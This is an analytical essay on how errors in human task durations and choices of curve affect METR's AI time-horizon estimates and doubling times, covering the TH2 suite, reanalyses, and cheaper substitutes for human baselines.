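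The other method, SIMEX (simulate and extrapolate), estimates what the horizon would be without duration errors by measuring how adding more error changes it. METR added random errors to the durations, as large as the errors it believed were already there, and refitted the curve. It repeated this 200 times at each of several error sizes, then extrapolated the trend back to zero error. For example, if doubling the error variance lengthens the average horizon by 50%, removing the original errors should divide the horizon by 1.5.

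For models before Claude Opus 4.5, the correction made little difference to the 50% horizon. For Opus 4.6, it cut the horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. At a doubling time of 131 days, that reduction equals nearly three months of progress. The 80% horizon rose by 9%, to 1 hour 16 minutes.

METR was less sure about this correction than about any other part of the analysis. When it added one more round of error to the Opus 4.6 data, the horizon rose by anywhere from 0 to 150%. METR's rough guess is that noise in the durations inflates the leading models' 50% horizons enough to justify cutting them by about 30%, but it could not rule out a cut anywhere from 0 to 60%.

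### Other shapes for the curve

The logistic curve is sensitive to occasional failures on easy tasks, which makes all of this worse. The regression penalizes unexpected failures more heavily. A failure on a task with a predicted success rate of 99.9% counts ten times as much as one on a task with a predicted rate of 50%, so a few failures on trivial tasks can flatten the whole curve.

METR had discussed this problem in January. A logistic curve has only two adjustable numbers, so its top and bottom cannot be fitted separately. An agent that improves on very hard tasks can therefore end up with a shorter 80% horizon. METR said that a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces, would be better if it could only fall as tasks got longer. It had kept the logistic curve partly because it wanted a method that was easy to understand.

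For the March note, METR tried eleven alternatives. One gave every model the same slope. Another capped the predicted success rate at 99.5%, a limit loosely based on how often people fail trivial tasks. A third used a Weibull curve, which engineers use to model how long parts last. Others gave surprising failures less weight, or averaged the results of tasks of similar length without assuming a particular formula.

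These choices changed Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of two. Most shortened the 50% horizon and lengthened the 80% horizon. Several other curves predicted unseen task families nearly as well as the shared slope, so the data are not enough to choose between them.

Correcting for noise brought the answers much closer together. The table gives the corrected 50% horizons of Opus 4.6.

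| Curve | All tasks | Change from correction | Private tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 7 h 38 min | −36% | 5 h 20 min |
| Logistic with a 99.5% limit | 7 h 4 min | −37% | 5 h 9 min |
| Logistic with one shared slope | 7 h 51 min | −6% | 5 h 36 min |
| Weibull | 6 h 49 min | −39% | 5 h 13 min |

The shared slope barely needs correcting, which is a good reason to use it. It comes from all the models together, and most of them have horizons far shorter than the tasks with the noisiest durations. The agreement in the first column is only limited evidence that the corrections are right, because all four results depend on the same assumptions about the size and form of the errors. If the estimates are too short on average, and not just noisy, all four corrections are wrong.

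### The November 2026 reanalysis

METR's note dealt mainly with how the errors affect individual horizons. On 29 November 2026, ErnestScribbler published a reanalysis that also covered their effect on the doubling time. ErnestScribbler replaced each recorded duration with a range of possible values to account for the small number of attempts at each task, failed attempts, and tasks that no one had completed, then calculated how the horizons and the doubling time varied.

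When ErnestScribbler included the uncertainty in human times, the confidence intervals on models' horizons became 14% wider. On a logarithmic scale, that would turn an interval of a factor of two either way into a factor of 2.2. The change is small, even though durations may be off by a factor of three or four, because independent errors partly cancel across many tasks and METR's intervals were already very wide because of the choice of tasks. If the two sources are independent, a 14% widening means that uncertainty in human times accounts for less than a quarter of the total variance.

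Shared errors do not cancel. ErnestScribbler calculated a factor of 2.3 for a shared error as large as the spread between people. This factor is the constant c from the first derivation, so the horizon changes by the same factor. Such an error could arise if METR's whole pool of baseliners were unusually fast. At 131 days per doubling, it would move the date at which models reach any given horizon by a little over five months.

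Counting failed attempts raised horizons by 28 to 47%, whereas METR's correction for noise lowers them. If both corrections applied in full to Opus 4.6 and could simply be multiplied, its horizon would be only 6 to 18% below the published 12 hours. Nobody has made the two corrections together, and they may interact. Still, the effect of counting failed attempts is a good reason to doubt that the published horizons of the best models are much too long, which METR's March note could easily suggest if read alone.

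The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation ErnestScribbler tried. The effect of failed attempts helps explain why. Suppose accounting for them raised the horizons of the earliest models in a three-year trend by 28% and those of the latest by 47%. The difference is only a fifth of a doubling, while the whole period contains more than eight doublings at METR's rate.

Failed attempts can have a much larger effect if they help define the horizon. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* uses METR's human data to draw a success curve for people as well as for models, and measures the task length up to which a model is more reliable than the baseliners. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period. People also fail more often on longer tasks, so a model's curve can stay above theirs across a wide range of task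 lengths, and a small improvement in the model can move the point where the curves cross by a lot. But many baseliners failed for reasons unrelated to the task, so the crossing point depends heavily on how METR ran its baselines, which makes the 1.9-month figure weak evidence about the speed of AI progress.

### Stronger people on harder tasks

ErnestScribbler could not test with the available data whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger baseliners. If METR did, the recorded durations of long tasks would be too short compared with those of short tasks. In the notation above, k would be less than 1, and the true doubling time would be shorter than the measured one.

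Suppose METR used typical contractors for one-minute tasks and people twice as fast for eight-hour tasks, with a gradual change in between. Eight hours is 8.9 doublings of a minute, but the recorded durations would cover only 7.9, so k would be 0.89. A measured doubling time of 131 days would then mean a true one of about 116. The effect would be much larger if baseliners' speed doubled between two hours and 32 hours instead. The recorded durations would cover only three of the four doublings in that range, so k would be 0.75 and the true doubling time within the range would be 98 days.

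An analyst cannot detect this bias from the times alone. If one group takes an hour on task A and another takes eight hours on task B, task B may be eight times as long, or it may be sixteen times as long and the second group twice as fast. If the analyst knew who made each attempt, people who attempted several tasks could link the groups, much as shared opponents let chess ratings compare players who have never met. Even then, the test might be inconclusive for the longest tasks, because few people have attempted more than one of them.

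### Does a doubling always mean the same amount of progress?

Even if the human times were exact, doubling a task's human duration might not always make it harder for AI by the same amount. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian estimated the shape of this relationship from METR's results instead of assuming a straight line.

Their simpler model changes one part of the formula:

log-odds of success = α − β × f(log₂ human duration)

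Here f is a spline that converts human time into difficulty for AI. Its slope can vary but is never negative, so longer tasks cannot become easier on average. All the systems share the same f and β, and only the ability α differs. METR had tried splines in March without improving on the shared-slope logistic curve. Nguyen and Fithian think this was probably because METR fitted a separate spline to each model. The results of all 26 systems help determine the shape of a shared spline.

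The second model uses item-response theory and gives each task its own difficulty:

difficulty = f(log₂ human duration) + family effect + task effect

The family effect allows related tasks to be unusually easy or hard together. The task effect covers the remaining variation in difficulty. The model gives less weight to repeated runs because they mostly have the same result.

In both models, difficulty barely rises with task length between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The horizon of a steadily improving system would therefore seem to jump as it passed through this range.

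Nguyen and Fithian tested the models by dividing the 79 task families into five groups, fitting each model to four groups and predicting the results on the fifth. They scored the predictions on 12 measures, which combined four scoring rules with three ways of weighting the tasks. Both models predicted better than the shared-slope logistic curve on all 12 measures, and that curve had predicted better than METR's original method on 11 of them.

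The improvement came largely from systems of the GPT-4 era, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Some of their new horizons fell outside METR's 95% intervals. For most individual systems, the difference in predictive accuracy was too small to distinguish from chance, and the evidence is convincing only when all systems are taken together. The three curves are nearly the same for the strongest systems, so the work does little to establish how long the horizons of the 2026 models are.

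The flat stretch may come partly from how METR built the suite. Kwa and colleagues noticed that success rates jumped at the boundary between the SWAA and HCAST tasks, at about one minute, and the flat stretch begins just beyond it. Overhead in the measured times for short tasks may also contribute. If a 12-minute task contains little more real work than a 6-minute one, it will be little harder for AI.

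Nguyen and Fithian do not try to separate these explanations. They say they assume that the human times are of good quality, that the tasks represent real work, and that one number can describe an AI system's ability. They examine the narrower questions of whether human time predicts AI success and whether equal ratios of human time mean equal gains in ability.

Nguyen and Fithian's ability scores closely match METR's published horizons, but the time horizons from their item-response model match them less well. METR's straight line seems to average out the flat stretch, so its chart may track general ability better than it tracks minutes of human work. Nguyen and Fithian still consider the chart valuable, but they argue that its vertical axis is not really a time horizon if difficulty does not rise in a straight line.

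For tasks beyond 30 hours, they sketch a hypothetical curve with new flat and steep sections. A straight-line model would not show these changes, so they recommend publishing the fitted f alongside any horizon from a suite with longer tasks. That is sensible, but a spline needs plenty of tasks wherever it bends. A handful of tasks between 30 and 200 hours would not be enough to reliably distinguish a real plateau from a few unusually easy tasks.

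### Errors that AI results cannot reveal

The two studies agree that individual horizons depend on the details of METR's method and that rapid exponential growth does not. This agreement is only limited confirmation, because ErnestScribbler varied the human times, while Nguyen and Fithian, who state that they do not challenge the exponential trend, kept those times fixed and varied the curve.

Neither study can detect an error that changes smoothly with task length. Suppose AI success really does follow the logistic formula in true durations. Substituting the recorded durations gives

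log-odds of success = [α + (β/k) × log₂(c)] − (β/k) × log₂(recorded duration)

This is the same kind of straight line with different numbers. It fits every pass and failure, and predicts unseen tasks, exactly as well as before. The spline would look straight and the item-response model would show nothing unusual, but the doubling time would still be wrong by a factor of k. Running more agents on the same tasks would not help.

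An error that begins abruptly at eight hours might show up as a kink in the spline, but so would a real change in how hard long tasks are for AI. If a group of tasks listed at 40 hours were no harder for agents than tasks listed at 10, the estimators might have overestimated their durations, or the tasks might really take 40 hours but consist mostly of routine work that agents do well. Random timing errors are just as hard to isolate, because the item-response model's task effect combines them with real differences in difficulty.

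The missing evidence has to come from timing people on tasks. METR could give the same group of baseliners both short and long tasks, with enough paid time to finish, and compare their times with the recorded durations. If the ratio of measured to recorded time stayed the same for tasks from one hour to 40 hours long, METR could rule out a large error in the doubling time over that range, even if every horizon were wrong by a factor of two.

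## Checking METR's November 2026 measurement

On 20 November 2026 METR published results from TH2, a suite with tasks of up to about 200 hours, or five weeks of full-time work. The longest task in TH1.1 took about 30 hours, and METR had warned since May that horizons above 16 hours were unreliable. TH2 also has more open-ended tasks, including some that no program can score.

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing the technology news outlet The Information, that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. A work week is roughly 40 hours, more than three times METR's corrected figure of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. "About a week" could describe a horizon of either 35 or 45 hours.

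Kinniment and colleagues estimate a doubling time of 3.6 months across TH1.1 and TH2, with a 95% interval of 2.1 to 4.9 months. At 3.6 months, horizons grow about tenfold a year, and the interval corresponds to growth of between 5.5 and 52 times a year.

Using TH1.1 alone, METR had found doubling times of 4.3 months for models released since 2023 and 2.9 months for those released since 2024. Both fall inside the new interval, so TH2 fits the earlier trend and is not evidence that progress has sped up or slowed down since January.

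### Cheaper and costlier tasks

METR also found that agents did somewhat worse on costlier tasks than on cheaper tasks of the same human length, but that their horizons doubled at similar rates on both. Tasks that take humans equally long can easily differ in cost. One 40-hour task might need only a laptop, while another needs days of computing on rented chips.

Because the doubling times are similar, having more costly tasks in a suite would make every model's horizon somewhat shorter but leave the slope of the trend about the same. The slope would change if the longer tasks were also the costlier ones. For example, if horizons on costly tasks are two-thirds as long as on cheap tasks, models would lose 0.58 of a doubling as the suite moved from cheap tasks to costly ones. At METR's rate, progress would seem to stall for about two months.

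Some failures on expensive tasks may also come from the test set-up. METR limits each run's time and tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes), then checks whether the model had enough tokens. An agent that runs out of tokens on a 100-hour task might have finished it with more.

### Tasks that need judgement

In one of the new tasks, models had to design AI evaluations that METR could use in its own research, and METR staff scored the designs. According to the news site Newsroom America, which summarised a report in MIT Technology Review, the staff found none of the designs useful. Yet Claude Opus 5.5 reached a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", while the models of a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". A design can apparently come close to METR's standard and still not be one its researchers would use.

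These grades show improvement but are hard to convert into hours. To give the task a human duration, METR would have to decide how good a design must be and then measure how long a person takes to produce one. A researcher might write a passable evaluation in two days and a good one in three weeks, and some qualified people might never write a good one. Requiring a good evaluation instead of a passable one would then multiply the human duration by more than seven, a bigger change than most timing errors would cause.

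In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In September, METR had tested Opus 5.5 before its release on five tasks (METR, 2026). One used a dataset of rated conceptual arguments, and another was a constrained version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a competition to train a small language model quickly. METR had access to the model for ten business days, but a 200-hour task takes a person 25 working days, so METR needs any human times for tasks that long before it gets access to a model.

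Training may explain part of the gap between these tasks and coding. AI companies can automatically reward a model for code that passes its tests, but rewarding a good choice of research direction is much harder, because finding out whether the choice was good may take months. METR had already found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when their work was scored as a whole rather than by an algorithm.

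METR acknowledges that it has few judgement tasks, which makes it hard to predict how fast models will improve on them. Matt Putz of METR told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told the magazine that he welcomed the more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended work.

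The work-week horizon therefore describes tasks with a checkable result. It does not measure the length of research project that a model can carry out half the time.

### How much rests on people's measured times

METR also acknowledges, as Faisal reports, that most of the human times in TH2 are estimates. It ran formal baselines for only three tasks. Some coverage gives a different impression. Newsroom America, for example, describes a task's difficulty as the time human testers took to finish it, which is true of most tasks in TH1.1 but not of TH2.

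Three tasks are too few to check the estimates. One successful baseline on each would measure the average bias only to within a factor of nearly five, given how widely METR's earlier estimates and baselines varied. Even unlimited attempts at the three tasks would narrow this only to a factor of about 3.4, because the estimators might have judged these tasks unusually well or badly. Three tasks also couldn't show whether the estimates get worse as tasks lengthen from 20 hours to 200.

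The reliability of the remaining durations depends a good deal on how many people estimated them. Suppose a suite has 30 tasks with estimated durations. If the errors are unrelated and as large as METR found before, the average error would be within about 30% four times out of five. But if the same two engineers estimated all 30 tasks, and both tend to estimate twice the time people need, the average would be twice as long as it should be.

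### How many tasks a 40-hour horizon needs

The precision of a 40-hour horizon depends mainly on how many tasks of about that length the suite contains.

The table shows the effect for a model with a true horizon of 40 hours. It assumes that METR knows the slope of the success curve (0.6 per doubling, as in the earlier examples) and the exact human durations, and that each task gives one independent pass or failure at close to even odds.

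| Tasks near 40 hours | 95% range for the horizon |
|---|---|
| 5 | 5 to 300 hours |
| 10 | 10 to 170 hours |
| 20 | 15 to 110 hours |
| 40 | 20 to 82 hours |
| 80 | 24 to 66 hours |

With 20 such tasks, METR could say with confidence that a model is well beyond the older leading models on TH1.1, but not whether its horizon is closer to two days or two weeks of work. Tasks further from 40 hours would add some information, and repeated runs would add a little.

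If all the durations were estimates with METR's usual spread and independent errors, the range for 20 tasks would widen to between 12 and 130 hours.

Timing people on 20 tasks of this length would cost $0.9 million to $1.6 million in wages, twice the earlier budget for ten tasks, so it is understandable that METR relied on estimates. If the published interval of 2.1 to 4.9 months comes from METR's usual bootstrap, it includes uncertainty from the choice of tasks but not from errors in their estimated lengths.

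ErnestScribbler's reanalysis widened the intervals on horizons by 14%. That is probably too small an allowance for TH2, because the reanalysis used METR's older data, in which most tasks had measured durations and the errors of many separate baseliners could partly cancel.

### A mismatch between the two suites

The doubling time could be wrong if TH2's durations are consistently too long or too short relative to TH1.1's. Most of the evidence for horizons of minutes and hours comes from TH1.1, which largely timed people doing the tasks, while the evidence beyond 16 hours comes from TH2, which largely relies on estimates. If TH2's durations alone were off by a factor of two, the trend would have a step where METR switches from mostly timed to mostly estimated durations.

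The effect of such a step depends on the period compared. The table compares a 40-hour horizon in November 2026 with Opus 4.6's corrected horizon of 12 hours and GPT-4's horizon of three and a half minutes. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 nine months before November 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023.

| TH2's recorded durations | True horizon in November 2026 | Doubling time since February 2026 | Doubling time since March 2023 |
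|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the true length | 20 hours | 12.2 months | 5.2 months |
| Correct | 40 hours | 5.2 months | 4.7 months |
| Half the true length | 80 hours | 3.3 months | 4.2 months |

Each figure uses only two models, so this tests sensitivity and doesn't replace METR's fitted trend. The error changes the doubling time by about a tenth over nearly four years, but over nine months it could make rapid progress look like a near standstill, or the reverse. The doubling time also depends on the starting point. METR's noise-corrected horizon for Opus 4.6 was 7 hours 38 minutes, and reaching 40 hours from there takes one doubling every 3.8 months instead of every 5.2.

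The direction of the error is unclear. The longest estimates in a suite tend to be too long, but METR looked for the best-qualified people for its three formal baselines. If the estimators also had exceptional specialists in mind, TH2's durations would be short compared with TH1.1's, for which METR mostly timed ordinary contractors. The true doubling time would then be shorter than METR's.

Two checks run on the earlier suites are of little use here. Capping every task at eight hours, as METR did in March, would remove the distinctions between longer tasks that TH2 is meant to measure. The HCAST contributor left out the tasks with estimated durations, but hardly any of this suite would remain without them.

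METR's correction for noise could still be useful, but it should be smaller than in March, provided that TH2 has a reasonable number of tasks between 40 and 200 hours. METR expected noise to inflate the horizons of models near the edge of the task suite. Opus 4.6 was close to the edge of TH1.1, whereas a model with a 40-hour horizon is more than two doublings below TH2's longest tasks. If the March figures did apply, a 30% cut would reduce a 40-hour horizon to 28 hours, and METR's full range of 0 to 60% would put it between 16 and 40 hours.

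The most direct check is to run the same models on both suites. If a model with a six-hour horizon on TH1.1 scored 12 hours on TH2, and several other models showed the same ratio, the suites would differ by a factor of two. METR could then remove the step from the trend, but it would not know which suite is right, because the difference could arise from TH2's tasks being easier for AI rather than from exaggerated durations. The check needs models for which neither suite is too easy or too hard, and these may be scarce. METR's results page lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a horizon.

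Kinniment and colleagues include robustness checks and an appendix of diagnostics with their results. Nguyen and Fithian had called for diagnostic plots six weeks earlier, especially for suites that add longer tasks. The update also includes a capability index, the MCI. An index can be a useful check if it depends only on which models pass which tasks, because errors in human durations cannot then affect it. If such an index kept rising steadily while the time horizon jumped, errors in the durations would be an obvious possible explanation. But the index could not confirm that a model's horizon is 40 hours, because converting its scores to hours would require human times.

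### From a work week to 200 hours

METR's simple extrapolation reaches a 200-hour horizon in July 2027. Going from 40 hours to 200 takes 2.3 doublings, or a little over eight months at 3.6 months per doubling.

Changing the starting horizon or the doubling time moves the date considerably. The table starts in mid-November 2026 and uses METR's central estimate and both ends of its interval.

| Horizon in November 2026 | 2.1 months per doubling | 3.6 months | 4.9 months |
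|---|---|---|---|
| 20 hours | June 2027 | November 2027 | March 2028 |
| 40 hours | April 2027 | July 2027 | October 2027 |
| 80 hours | February 2027 | April 2027 | May 2027 |

Even under the slowest combination, models reach a 200-hour time horizon in less than a year and a half. A factor-of-two error in the human task durations moves the central date by 3.6 months, about as much as going from the middle of METR's interval to either end. More accurate human times would matter little for policy that depends on whether such models arrive this decade, but a great deal for a company that wants to know whether it has six months or twelve to prepare.

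The table also assumes that growth stays exponential. In 2025, METR found that an exponential fitted the horizons much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a fixed date. METR has not fitted a curve that levels off, because it has seen no sign of slowing and because small changes in the data would give very different ceilings.

METR may be unable to confirm the July date with TH2. TH1.1 became unreliable at about half the length of its longest task. If the same happens with TH2, it will become unreliable at around 100 hours, which the leading models will reach in about April 2027. Before then, METR would have to write tasks much longer than 200 hours and estimate their durations.

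How surprising the new result is also depends on the human durations. In January, Cotra forecast the longest horizon on METR's software tasks at the end of 2026, with a median of 24 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. By March, Cotra thought this forecast was much too conservative. A work-week horizon, or 40 hours, is at the 80th percentile, which would suggest that progress was again faster than expected. But if TH2's durations are 1.7 times too long, the true horizon is about 24 hours, which matches Cotra's median.

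The day after METR's update, Naam (2026) criticised such extrapolations on different grounds in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Naam calculates that, at 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times those in Google's. Naam argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a program has to grade them, and credits METR with working on the problem.

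The comparison does not test TH2, because Naam's horizons come from converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index and not from METR's new tasks. The conversion may account for some of the gap, and so may exaggerated human durations, but the durations would have to be about 33 times too long to explain all of it, far more than the factor of four METR found for most of its estimates. Much of the gap more likely comes from the difference between a self-contained task and ordinary work inside a company.

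## Cheaper substitutes for timing whole tasks

Timing people on long tasks is expensive, so researchers have used or proposed several cheaper ways to judge how much work an agent can do. Some still use human hours as the unit but measure fewer of them, while others don't use hours at all.

### Timing a random sample

METR could estimate the length of every long task, then pay people to complete only a few tasks drawn at random. It could use the average error in the estimates for those tasks to correct the other estimates. For example, if a suite has 60 long tasks and METR gets one successful baseline on each of six, it could use those six baselines to correct the other 54 estimates.

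| Estimated duration | Measured duration | Measured ÷ estimated |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 15 hours | 1.5 |
| 16 hours | 4 hours | 0.25 |
| 24 hours | 48 hours | 2.0 |
| 40 hours | 12 hours | 0.3 |
| 80 hours | 64 hours | 0.8 |
| 120 hours | 30 hours | 0.25 |

The geometric mean of the ratios is 0.6, so METR would multiply the other 54 estimates by 0.6. A task estimated at 50 hours would be recorded as 30 hours. The successful attempts took 173 hours. At the 2025 success rate and pay of $200 to $350 an hour, timing the six sampled tasks would cost $68,000 to $119,000, about a tenth of the cost of timing all 60.

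Six tasks give only a rough correction. The 95% range for the average ratio runs from about 0.22 to 1.6, so METR could not be sure that the estimates were too long. The three shortest estimates in the table are nearly right on average, while the three longest are about two and a half times too long. This difference could be chance or the kind of error that distorts a doubling time. To find out, METR would have to draw tasks from several length bands and correct each band separately.

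The sample also has to be random, because a correction based only on tasks for which METR could easily find experts might not apply to the others. If nobody finished one of the chosen tasks, METR would have to record it as, say, "longer than 60 hours" instead of replacing it with an easier one. Even a random sample corrects only the suite it was drawn from. After building TH1.1, METR stressed the importance of defining the distribution of tasks it wants to measure, which is a separate problem from timing them.

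The closest real example comes from a February note on time savings from coding agents. METR (2026) had a language model read transcripts from seven of its technical staff and estimate how long the work would have taken without AI. METR checked the model against 34 known durations and warned that the result might not generalise. Epoch AI later adapted the method to pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase). It reported that METR's model came within a factor of two to three of human estimates, but it did not rely on that check because its own model was given the code changes and not the full transcripts. When Epoch AI let the model reason for longer about 20 pull requests, the median estimate changed by only 10%. The estimates are therefore fairly stable, but they could still all be too high or all be too low.

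### Fixed time budgets

RE-Bench measures how far people get in a fixed time instead of how long they take to finish. METR had 61 experts make 71 attempts, of eight hours each, at seven machine-learning problems. A score of 0 means no improvement on the starting program, and 1 means matching a strong reference solution. People scored above 0 in 82% of attempts and matched or beat the reference in 24%.

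METR knew in advance that the 71 attempts would take 568 hours, which would cost $57,000 to $142,000 at its advertised rates. It also got a usable result from every attempt, because someone who gets stuck still gets a score.

METR then compared people with the best agents of late 2024 at equal total time budgets. With two hours, the agents scored four times as high as the people. With eight hours, the people scored slightly higher, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the agents. But nobody worked on a problem for 32 hours, because for the longer budgets METR took the best result from several separate attempts. One person working for four days may do much better than the best of four people working for a day each.

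In this case, people overtake agents at a time budget of a little under eight hours. That figure differs from a time horizon because working faster helps agents in this comparison, whereas a time horizon ignores their speed. The comparison also requires tasks on which more time can keep improving the score, such as making a program faster. It would reveal little about a bug that people either fix or don't.

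For week-long work, METR could record each person's score after 5, 10, 20 and 40 hours, so one long attempt would supply four comparisons. Testing ten people this way would cost $80,000 to $140,000 at METR's 2026 rates. As agents improve, people will need longer to overtake them, and the budgets will have to grow. In a July note on AI R&D, METR (2026) found that most benchmarks in the field had either no human baseline or only a score at 8 or 40 hours. METR proposes measuring the horizon in dollars spent instead. It spent more than $10,000 on runs of the NanoGPT problem, and its preliminary estimate for agents was still $0 to $3,000, so this unit is not yet precise either.

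### The calendar time of a team

One of Cotra's colleagues proposed measuring a task by the calendar time a large team would need, because this might better reflect its intrinsic difficulty. A thousand one-hour maths problems would then count as about an hour, while a year's work on one conjecture might still count as a year.

Suppose a project needs 10 hours of design, then six independent parts of 25 hours each, then 20 hours to fit them together. One person would need 180 hours, but a team of six could finish in 55. An agent that completed the project would get credit for a 55-hour task, so METR could include divisible projects in a suite without inflating the horizon.

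Measuring team time would produce a result sooner but would not cost less. At ten hours a week, one person would need 18 weeks for this project and the team would need five and a half. METR would still have to pay for at least 180 hours of work, plus meetings, and it would get only one duration from six recruits. That duration would also depend on the size of the team and how well someone divided the work. METR could time the parts separately and add up those on the longest chain of steps that must happen in order, but that would leave out the coordination that makes large projects slow.

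The switch would also make progress seem to slow as models reached projects that people can divide among themselves. One person and a team take about the same time on a one-hour task, so short horizons would hardly change, while long ones would shrink by a factor of three or more.

### Records of real work

AI companies already have plenty of tasks, because their researchers give work to agents all day. They only need to work out afterwards whether the agent succeeded and how long a person would have taken, without writing tasks or recruiting baseliners.

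OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a post from September, describes how the company uses an AI classifier to judge whether the agent succeeded and groups tasks by the estimated time a human would take. A second post with the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), updated the method on 18 November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the new success rates, shown in the first two rows of the table. These rates count only tasks that agents finished without human intervention. The other rows come from a success curve drawn through each month's two figures, with each time band reduced to its geometric mean.

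| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 h 13 min |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

A curve through two points is a crude tool, and the 80% horizons lie far below both bands.

The condition about intervention matters. In September, OpenAI reported that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks of the previous six months had involved at least one intervention. In the same post, it said it had built an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks lasting a few days. The two statements are compatible because the intern works under human direction.

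The estimated hours are the weakest part of these records, because an agent did the work and there is usually no human time to compare with the estimate. OpenAI's September analysis also excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. If a third of all outcomes were uncertain, a reported success rate of 46% could mean a true rate anywhere from 31% to 64%.

The success rate can also change because people delegate different tasks, even if the agents stay the same. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI estimated that between August and mid-October agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. If monitoring grew from a fifth to half of a workload containing only these two kinds of task, overall success would rise from 36% to 52%. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) also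 notes that researchers may simply have learned what to delegate.

The bias can also go in the opposite direction, since people hand over harder work as agents improve. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The share of individual users who made at least one request estimated at more than eight human hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. Virtualization Review (2026) reports that the share reached 25.6% by May, that a model estimated the durations, and that the sample included only users who had let OpenAI train on their requests. Sorting tasks by length removes some of this bias, but a three-hour task in October may still be harder than one in March.

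OpenAI could separate the two effects by keeping a random sample of March's tasks, with the files as they were then, and giving those tasks to each new model. Paying researchers to do some of the same tasks without AI would also check the hours.

Google has released data of this kind for its Gemini 4 Argon model. Naam's calculations imply an 80% horizon of about 9 minutes on Google's internal tasks, versus about 12 at OpenAI. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, although agents are automating some components with people still involved.

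Anthropic publishes a different measure, the share of its AI research and development work that Claude leads. According to The Rundown AI, this share was 26% in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. Anthropic weights tasks by human working time, so errors in the hours affect this figure too. The measure also relies partly on Claude's own ratings, and it cannot be compared directly with OpenAI's.

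### Indices that need no human times

The Epoch Capabilities Index ranks models by their overall scores on many benchmarks. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, Epoch AI explains the statistics behind a similar index for mathematics, which uses the models' answers to individual questions:

log-odds of a correct answer = a × (θ − b)

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds the values that best fit all the models' answers, then adjusts the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, to match the main index.

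An index takes almost no human time and can combine many benchmarks, so it doesn't depend on one suite with a few long tasks. Epoch AI used it to check whether progress had sped up. The main index, the mathematics index and METR's time horizons all showed faster progress when reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, arrived. An index based on WeirdML's unusual machine learning problems showed no speed-up. Epoch AI warns that the three faster measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where companies can easily check answers and train on them. The same training could lift all three, so their agreement is weaker evidence of a general speed-up than it appears.

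To convert an index into hours, an analyst takes models that have both an index score and a METR horizon and fits a line:

log₂(horizon) = u + v × index score

Suppose a model with a score of 130 has a horizon of 20 minutes and one with a score of 150 has a horizon of 160 minutes. The horizon doubles three times over those 20 points, so at that rate a model with a score of 165 would get a horizon of 12.7 hours. If the true rate were 2.5 or 3.5 doublings per 20 points, its horizon would be about 10 or 16 hours.

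All the hours in this calculation come from METR's human durations, so the conversion carries over any error in them. *How to game the METR plot* shows how little else the hours depend on. It recovered the exponential trend from each model's overall accuracy, the list of task lengths and an assumed constant slope, without looking at which tasks any model had passed. The conversion also assumes that the line continues beyond the models used to fit it, and METR's horizons above 16 hours on TH1.1 were unreliable.

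### Naam's 33-fold gap

Naam's criticism combines the last two methods by comparing horizons converted from the Epoch Capabilities Index with the companies' records of real work. The 33-fold gap for OpenAI and the 41-fold gap for Google are for matching models at 80% success. Naam finds ratios of 111 and 114 for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario that forecast very rapid progress. For 1 September 2026, Naam's reconstruction of the frontier gives a horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict.

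The choice of 80% accounts for part of this. In the table of OpenAI's results, the implied 80% horizon barely changed between March and October, while the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, a rate close to the slow end of METR's interval for TH2. The gap is also smaller at 50%. If a matching model has a converted 80% horizon of about six and a half hours (33 times 12 minutes), and its 50% horizon is four to six times as long, as Kwa and colleagues found for earlier models, the gap at 50% is still very large, at roughly 12- to 18-fold.

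In an addendum, Naam addresses three objections, including that the Epoch Capabilities Index may not be the ideal measure. The conversion could easily be off by a factor of two, but a factor of 33 would be hard to explain.

Another is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Naam's matched comparison allows for this, since it compares each company's data with the converted horizon of a comparable model. A lead by one company could help explain why the ratio for OpenAI rises from 33 to 133 when the comparison switches to the frontier, but it can't explain the ratio of 33 in the matched comparison. Naam also complains that Anthropic has not published data as detailed as OpenAI's, which would settle the matter.

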